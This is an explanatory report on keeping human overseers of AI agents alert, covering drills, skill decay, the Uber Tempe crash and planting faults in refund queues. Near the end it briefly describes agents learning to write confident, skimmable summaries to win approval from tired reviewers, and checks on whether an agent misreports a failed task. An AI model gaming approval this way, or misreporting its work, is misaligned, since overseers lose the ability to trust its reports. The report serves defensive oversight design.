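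**Failed stops.** If the stop button fails, the team needs a second, independent way to halt payments, such as asking the payment provider to block the agents' access. It also needs a rule for when to switch, because people may keep pressing a button that isn't working. With the improved times, the supervisor presses stop at minute six. If payments continue a minute later and the second method takes one minute, confirmation comes at minute ten, which leaves no margin. Cutting the electricity may not stop the agents. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

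One drill tests whether the overseers know who decides when the executive is on a flight and the supervisor is at lunch. The retailer could let any overseer on the shift stop the agents if the supervisor does not answer within 30 seconds.

In the false-alarm scenario, the retailer recalls a faulty heater, and refunds jump to 250 a minute, all of them correct. The alert appears, and the overseer checks three payments and finds nothing wrong. The right decision is to let the agents continue while the checks go on, because stopping them for two hours would make 30,000 customers wait for their refunds.

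If a deployer's drills stage only real faults, a team that stops the system at every alert would get a perfect score. Including false alarms matters even more where stopping the system is dangerous. Switching off an insulin delivery system, for example, endangers the patient unless somebody takes over the dosing. Slowing or limiting the system can be a better first step. Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, describes the bill's powers as restrictions first, with shutdown as a last resort.

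### Discussion exercises, simulator drills and live drills

| Type | What it tests | What it can miss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | Who would decide, and on what evidence | Whether the controls, logins and telephone numbers work | False confidence |
| Simulator drill | The whole response, with times | Differences between the copy and the live system | Habits that do not suit the live system |
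| Live drill | Whether the real agents stop and restart | Faults that are too dangerous to stage | Real harm |

A discussion is cheap and suits executives, who mainly have to make decisions. But participants can say "I would call the bank" without finding out that nobody answers there after six o'clock. A simulator drill exposes more of these problems without putting payments at risk.

A live drill gives the best evidence about the control itself, but it can cause the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. In October 2011, ten months before its major loss, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend with test data. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The review after a drill can also be too narrow. Knight made several changes to the system concerned, but according to the SEC it did not consider whether it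 could prevent erroneous orders from its other systems.

A sensible live drill for the retailer would stop the real agents for five minutes at a quiet hour, without staging a fault. The technical responder would first check that payments in progress won't be lost or sent twice.

Announced drills suit new staff and new procedures. But staff who expect a failure at ten o'clock will be watching for it, so the drill is a poor measure of how quickly they would notice a real one. An unannounced drill measures this better and shows who is available. It can also frighten people, prompt a real call to the bank, or lead staff to dismiss a later emergency as another exercise. The controller therefore needs a code phrase that ends the drill at once, and outside organisations need to know about the drill beforehand. Announcing the week but not the hour is a reasonable compromise. An unannounced live drill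 combines the risks of live and unannounced drills and is rarely justified.

### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Most publicly described AI exercises are discussions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research institute. Participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also asked for more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient. A government has to know who is behind an attack to choose its response, but the retailer can stop its own agents without knowing what went wrong.

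*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two earlier discussions about how companies and governments would work together on AI security incidents. In April 2026 the US Army held a half-day exercise with 14 technology executives, but its purpose was to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026).

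*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) describes a simulator that is closer to the refund drill. Engineers take command during a simulated failure of an online shop, investigate it with monitoring tools and deal with colleagues played by language models. Kalache applies Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to engineers whose AI tools now resolve routine incidents, and adds that watching or questioning the AI does not replace practice. Kalache works for Rootly, a partner in the simulator, and so has an interest in the conclusion.

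### What nuclear and trading rules require

Nuclear operators practise a standard list of 27 events (eCFR). Twelve are due every year, including plant shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The other 15 are due every two years and include an emergency shutdown, a failed nuclear instrument and control rods that will not move. Control rods slow the reaction, so if they will not move, operators have lost one way of stopping the reactor. The list also covers conditions that require emergency boration, which slows the reaction by adding boron to the cooling water. An AI deployer's drill list could likewise include both the failure of its stop control and the use of another way to stop the system.

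The rule also makes practice less risky. If a plant uses its real control panel to simulate an emergency, operators discuss what they would do and don't have to touch the controls. A simulator used to evaluate operators must reproduce the plant accurately.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading focus more on the technology. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the responsible algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so the firm also needs arrangements for shutting down its algorithms and managing the positions they leave behind.

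| Duty in the 2017 regulation | Counterpart for the refund agents |
|---|---|
| Alerts within five seconds of the event | An alert as soon as payments exceed the limit |
| A system that disables itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | An automatic hold on payments and a named person who may restart |
| Periodic tests of contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours | Calling the executive and the bank on a Sunday evening |
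| A yearly stress test at twice the highest volume of the past six months, without affecting live trading | Testing the stop control in a copy at twice the busiest hour |
| A yearly test of business continuity arrangements, including the policy for using the kill function | A yearly test of the stop, the manual fallback and the restart |

The regulation's version of a safe-state requirement is that shutting down must not create disorderly trading. Staff must respond to problems "in a timely manner", but the regulation sets no time limit and does not require a timed drill. A firm could therefore have a working kill function and a written policy without knowing how long its staff would take to use them.

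### How quickly people forget

Research on skill decay can help a deployer choose the interval between drills, but it does not give a single answer. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a skill. On average, performance fell by 0.65 standard deviations after one to three months and by 1.27 after more than a year. But it fell by 1.01 in studies that tested people after only one to seven days, probably because different studies used different tasks. The averages therefore do not form a single forgetting curve.

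Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy suffered more than speed (1.00 against 0.32). After a long gap, a team might therefore still act quickly but stop the wrong thing. The loss was also much greater when people were tested under different conditions from those they trained in (2.07 against 0.94). Only four results support the larger figure, but the difference is a reason to hold drills on the normal screens and during normal shifts.

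Studies disagree about whether people lose skill faster in fixed procedures or in tasks that need judgement. Stopping the agents is a fixed procedure, with the same clicks in the same order, while deciding whether a surge is a fault or a product recall takes judgement. Arthur and colleagues expected skill in fixed sequences to fade faster but found the opposite, with decay of 0.71 for fixed sequences and 1.04 for open-ended tasks. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in fixed sequences. Both found more decay in tasks with greater mental demands.

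This disagreement matters less than it seems, because remembering a procedure and exercising judgement need different kinds of practice anyway. A short checklist beside the screen can help people remember the procedure, and the drill then tests whether the checklist is correct and easy to find. Judgement needs practice on varied cases, because no checklist covers every surge.

### Choosing an interval

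The largest recent review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, 13 months when they measured speed, and 11 months when they measured a mixture. A simple retention curve assumes that people lose the same fraction of the remaining gain every month:

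share of the gain retained = 0.5^(months without practice ÷ months until half is lost)

| Months without practice | Accuracy retained | Speed retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 85% |
| 6 | 53% | 73% |
| 12 | 28% | 53% |

The shape of the curve is an assumption. If accuracy instead fell in a straight line, 54% of the gain would remain after six months, almost the same as in the table, but only 8% after a year. Estimates for long gaps are therefore much less certain.

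To apply the curve to the refund drill, suppose an unpractised team takes 18 minutes and a freshly drilled team takes eight, a gain of ten minutes. The team stays within the ten-minute limit as long as it retains at least 80% of that gain. With the 11-month figure for mixed measures, it would do so for about three and a half months, so quarterly drills would be enough.

However, each overseer needs that practice, and a drill involves only one shift. The retailer has nine overseers and three take part at a time, so with one drill a quarter, each would practise only every nine months. By then, the curve predicts a time of more than 12 minutes. Monthly drills that rotate through the overseers would give each of them one a quarter. Twelve two-hour drills with three overseers each take 72 hours a year, or about 0.4% of the roster.

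The calculation assumes that overseers get no practice between drills, that each drill fully restores their skill and that a team forgets at the same rate as an individual. The underlying studies also concern skills with a physical component, which may fade more slowly than the mostly mental skills an overseer uses.

Medical studies show that a particular skill can decay at a rate far from the average. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, far more than the curve predicts. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway care declines four to six months after training, but skill in inserting dialysis catheters declines only after a year. The shortest time to measurable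 decay in *Surgery and technical skill decay* is 11 weeks, for the harder keyhole-surgery tasks. A quarterly drill is therefore a reasonable start. The retailer can adjust the interval once it has its own results, for example by drilling less often if times after three months are no worse than after one.

Extra drills are needed between the scheduled ones when the system changes, such as when it gets a new stop control, a new supervisor or an update that alters how the agents fail.

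According to earlier research cited by Arthur and colleagues, people remember a skill better if they keep practising after their first success. But repeating one script can make a team look better prepared than it is. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in refresher training handled instrument failures no better than other pilots, and suspected that the training repeats a few familiar failures. A refund team that has rehearsed only a faulty update may blame an update for any fault and restore the old version before stopping payments. At Knight, removing the new software spread the fault. The steps for stopping can stay the same in every drill, but the fault, the first sign of it and the people available should change.

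### Whether drills improve real responses

The evidence that people forget unused skills is much stronger than the evidence that drills improve responses to real emergencies. Emergencies are rare, and organisations that drill often may also have better staff and equipment, so a simple comparison between them could mislead. The review *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* reports that even in medicine, studies rely heavily on simulation and checklists, and data on senior doctors are sparse. A better simulator score shows that people have learned something, but not that they would use it with a patient.

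People who argue for drills usually cite aviation, as Kalache does. Kalache's examples include TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which lost power from one engine shortly after take-off. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airline pilots already rehearse engine failures in simulators, so the accident also shows that rehearsal does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

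The stronger reason to drill AI overseers is that drills reveal problems. The refund drill exposed a slow alert and a missing rule about authority, and the retailer can correct both even if staff forget the exercise. To find out whether practice also helps, the retailer can time the same steps whenever staff stop the agents for a real fault. If the steps take eight minutes in drills and 15 in real incidents, the drills are leaving out something important, such as a full queue or the fear of stopping the service unnecessarily.

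## Checking overseers' performance during daily work

Tests and drills measure how well overseers perform when they expect something to go wrong. They may perform worse on an ordinary shift, partly because real faults are so rare that checking can seem a formality after a week without one. Phone calls and hurried colleagues can also distract them, and the agents may have changed since the test. A deployer therefore needs a way to measure performance in daily work.

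### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes an operator with a good record. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included a written test, a driving test and practice with dummies that stepped into the road. The operator had since completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had never received a reprimand, and had won an Uber performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

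During the trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down towards it for nearly a third of the time. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without incident. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly, and its designers relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. The operator looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

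Uber banned phones and had a camera filming the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped sending a second person in each car. That person could have noticed a hazard, and their presence would have reminded the operator to watch the road.

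The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. It found no sign that fatigue or lack of knowledge had played a part, so more training or rest would probably not have helped. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

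When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Such a system can detect when a driver isn't looking at the road, but not when a driver who is looking fails to notice something.

### Planted threats in airport screening

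Airport screeners look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The basic idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

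The software typically adds a threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the threat's image disappears and the screener has to examine the bag again. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The software also alerts screeners when they have missed a planted threat, and it records every catch and miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate for planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real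 items, a lower share than of the planted ones. Catch rates for planted threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

Comparing people's scores reliably takes many planted threats. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. It reached 0.7 after about 100 planted threats, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, which took an average of 214 planted threats.

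Over the four years, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 because catch rates had become so high that the scores hardly separated one screener from another. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have come to recognise the stored images, but the data don't show which.

Some planted threats also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

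The airport's software also recorded no usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the software did not separate these rejections from mistaken ones.

The scores are also useless if nobody collects them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires managers to check screeners' scores every month and retrain anyone below a target. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes this system, along with the TSA's annual proficiency tests and about 6,500 covert tests a year. But the review found that some airports had not reported complete results for 2009 to 2014, and that the TSA did not analyse the results it had for national trends. The TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in late 2016.

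### Planting faults in the refund queue

The retailer can plant faults in much the same way. Suppose a customer asks for a €60 refund on a lamp. The software shows the approver an altered payment history that includes an earlier refund for the same lamp.

**Choosing the fault.** The planted faults should copy errors that the agents make, including the rare and costly ones. They also have to be consistent across the retailer's records. If the earlier refund appears in the payment history but not in the ledger, approvers will learn to look for the mismatch. To check for such clues, the retailer can mix planted faults with old real ones and ask experienced approvers which are which. If they do much better than guessing, the planted faults look artificial. The retailer should also replace some of the planted faults regularly, before approvers recognise them.

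To prevent any real effect, the software holds the real refund and disconnects both buttons from the payment system while the altered case is on the screen. If the software crashes, the refund stays on hold. An approver might phone the customer about the supposed duplicate, so the software has to reveal the alteration as soon as the approver opens the customer's contact details. The retailer must keep decisions on altered cases out of any data it uses to train or assess the agents.

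If a classifier screens the refunds first, it could remove the planted faults before an approver sees them. Under a European Commission rule, airport software that automatically clears simple X-ray images must not clear images with planted threats. The retailer can plant faults after the classifier has run to test the approvers alone, or before it runs to test the classifier and approvers together.

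Immediately after the decision, the software shows the approver that the fault was planted and which record revealed it. Without this, approvers would conclude that the agents make more mistakes than they do, which was Bainbridge's objection to raising a computer's failure rate. The approver then reviews the real refund from scratch, because it may also contain a fault.

**Logging the result.** The log should contain the kind of fault, the decision, the time spent, the records opened, the queue length and how long the approver had been reviewing, which helps the retailer find out why approvers miss faults. For example, CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of planted threats at working checkpoints, which found that screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high.

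The retailer has to decide what a miss triggers before the checks start. After one miss, the approver sees the explanation and carries on. After two in the same half-hour turn, the approver could swap tasks early. Four misses in ten lead to a retest, as in the rule for known faults. If several approvers miss the same fault, the retailer examines the screen and the records instead.

Suppose the software plants one fault in every 100 reviews, at random. On the old 12-hour shift, with 360 reviews, an approver would meet about 3.6 planted faults a shift and reach 29 in about eight shifts. Under the new roster, with 87 reviews a shift, an approver would need about 33 shifts, or seven weeks, to reach 29. The whole team would meet about five a day and reach 29 within six days.

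Whether 29 is enough depends on the question. An approver who catches all 29 has passed the same test that NASA uses for its inspectors, but the number is too small for comparing approvers with each other. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula accurately predicted how reliability grew with the number of planted threats:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

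Here k is the new number of faults divided by the old number. If 100 planted refund faults also gave a reliability of 0.7, then 29 would give only 0.40. Reaching 0.8 would take about 171 faults, or roughly ten months of work for each approver.

Planting also raises the share of faulty refunds in approvers' queues from 0.2% to about 1.2%, which can itself make approvers readier to object. Suppose it raises false alarms from 0.1% to 0.3% for the approver who passed the competence test but caught only 73% of faults in the live queue. At the same sensitivity, that approver's catch rate would rise to 83%, with about 20 extra false alarms per 10,000 refunds. The improvement is real, but it probably lasts only as long as the planting does. If the retailer planted faults for one week a year, it would measure a catch rate of 83%, but the rate would be 73% for the other 51 weeks. Planting at a low,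 steady rate all year avoids this. Even then, the benefit may be mostly limited to the kinds of fault that the retailer plants, as Becker and colleagues found with their known targets.

Planted faults do not suit every job. Nobody can safely show a false hazard to a person in a moving car, so a company like Uber has to rely more on simulators, cameras and a second person.

### Signals from ordinary work

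The software already records other things that might reveal careless review. Mitchell and colleagues list several in their inventory of ways to support overseers, including their own idea of tracking requests for evidence, but they did not test any of them.

| Signal | Possible sign of poor review | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or complicated cases take no longer than simple ones | Approvers have gained experience, or records load faster |
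| Override rate | Approvers disagree with the agents less often, especially late in a shift or on harder cases | The agents make fewer mistakes |
| Requests for more evidence | Approvers open no extra records when a refund is large | The main screen already shows what they need |
| Second review of a sample | A colleague finds faults that the approver passed | The policy is unclear, or the colleague is wrong |

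The override rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. In the invented figures below, it halves in two cases, for different reasons. In the first, an update halves the agents' errors and puts the payment history on the main screen, so fewer sound refunds look suspicious. In the second, the agents stay the same, but the approvers start approving half of the refunds without reading them.

| Per 10,000 refunds | Before | Better agents | Less attentive approvers |
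|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty refunds proposed | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Faulty refunds blocked | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Sound refunds blocked | 499 | 250 | 250 |
| Override rate | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Faulty refunds paid | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Planted faults caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A manager who looks only at the overrides sees the same figures in both cases, including the eight correct overrides. Reviews would probably also get shorter in both cases. But the retailer loses six times as much to faulty refunds when the approvers are inattentive.

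Planted faults can show within four days whether the approvers are still attentive, because the team meets 20 of them in that time. Attentive approvers would catch about 16, compared with about eight for inattentive approvers. If the retailer takes 13 or more catches as a sign that the approvers are still attentive, it will be wrong only 2% or 3% of the time, whether or not they are.

A second review is slower. A colleague judges a random sample of approved refunds from the original records, without seeing what the agent or the approver decided. Reviewing a sample of 500 takes more than 12 hours, and the chance that it includes even one missed fault is 10% with the better agents and 46% with the inattentive approvers. A review that finds no missed faults is therefore weak evidence that the approvers are performing well.

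The colleague can learn more from a small sample by looking at how the approver checked. For 50 refunds, the colleague notes which records a proper check needed and compares them with the records the approver opened. Attentive approvers will have opened nearly all of them, and inattentive ones only about half. Any record the approver didn't open went unread, though they may also have opened some without reading them. Software can also search the whole ledger for duplicates at the end of each month, which finds nearly all of them with little effort.

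Second review is still necessary because it can uncover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The retailer could have a colleague review every refund above €300 and a random sample of the rest. In Gaube and colleagues' medical example, a senior radiologist audits decisions similarly. However, the reviewer may miss the same faults as the approver.

Mistaking inattention for progress can also change how the agents behave. If a developer trains them to win approval, and tired approvers accept whatever reads smoothly, the agents can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but have not observed it in a deployed system. They suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires, and comparing its summaries with the raw log of what it did. A deployer can also give the agent a task it cannot complete,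 such as summarising a deleted file, to check whether it reports the failure.

### Objections to the effort, and the risk of gaming

One objection to spending this much effort on overseers is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Part of their evidence that overseers' abilities decline comes from personal accounts and from brain recordings of people writing essays, which are weak evidence that overseers will miss faults. A deployer that plants faults throughout the year can check whether its own overseers are adapting.

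Better explanations and logs won't fully solve the problem, though others argue they will and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Explanations can be wrong or make people trust an output too much, and better displays don't prevent fatigue during long sessions.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway. Training on users' approval does not remove the need for oversight either, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage scrutiny. The objection is stronger for a narrow task like refunds, if the retailer's own trial shows that approvers add little.

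Mitchell and colleagues also warn about their own proposals. Monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and an employer can reuse the data for other purposes, such as evaluating performance. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the retailer demands at least 90 seconds per refund, an approver can leave the case open while reading the news. If it sets a minimum override rate, approvers will block sound refunds to reach it. A bonus for catching planted faults would reward people for learning to tell which faults are planted. Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks against the benefits.

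### Using the data fairly

Under EU rules, many airports take screeners who score low on planted threats off X-ray work until they have retrained and passed a test. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A deployer that uses planted tests does not have to attach the same consequences to them. The following rules would reduce the risk of misuse, though data-protection and labour law may require more.

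- Tell overseers beforehand that the software plants faults, what it records and who can see the results.
- Collect only what helps to explain missed faults. A list of opened records does, while a constant webcam recording of someone who reviews refunds does not.
- Give managers the team's combined results. Show individual results only to the overseer and a trainer.
- Do not use the results to set pay, rank people or dismiss them. If someone's results are poor, a proper competence test should come before any decision about their job.
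- Let overseers challenge a result, since a planted fault may be ambiguous or badly made.
- Delete individual results after a year.

Rankings would be unfair even if managers meant well. Each approver meets about 18 planted faults a month. If all nine had a true catch rate of 80%, chance alone would typically put the best monthly score about 28 points above the worst. A manager might praise one person and retrain another who was equally good. Some people would also get harder faults than others. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling results over a longer period and accounting for each image's difficulty.

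### What to change when misses rise

A month of the team's combined results is enough to guide decisions. Suppose the approvers see 156 planted faults in a month and catch 119 (76%), below the retailer's standard of 80%. They caught 88 of 104 (85%) when the queue was short, but only 31 of 52 (60%) when ten or more refunds were waiting. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The approvers can find the faults but skip checks when they are rushed, so the retailer should add a person at busy times or hold the excess refunds. Sending everyone on a course would make the queue longer by taking people away from it.

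Other patterns suggest other remedies. If misses rise only when somebody is ill, the team has too few people to cover absences. If nearly everyone fails to catch payments to a stranger's account, the account holder's name may be hard to find on the screen. The problem is likely to be individual only if one approver keeps missing faults that colleagues catch in the same conditions. Even then, coaching and a retest come first, because the cause could be poor eyesight, illness or a procedure that nobody explained.

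Some conduct calls for discipline, such as watching television while supervising a moving car. But before the crash in Tempe, Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones and retrained nine others, and it still left operators alone in their cars while almost nobody checked the videos.
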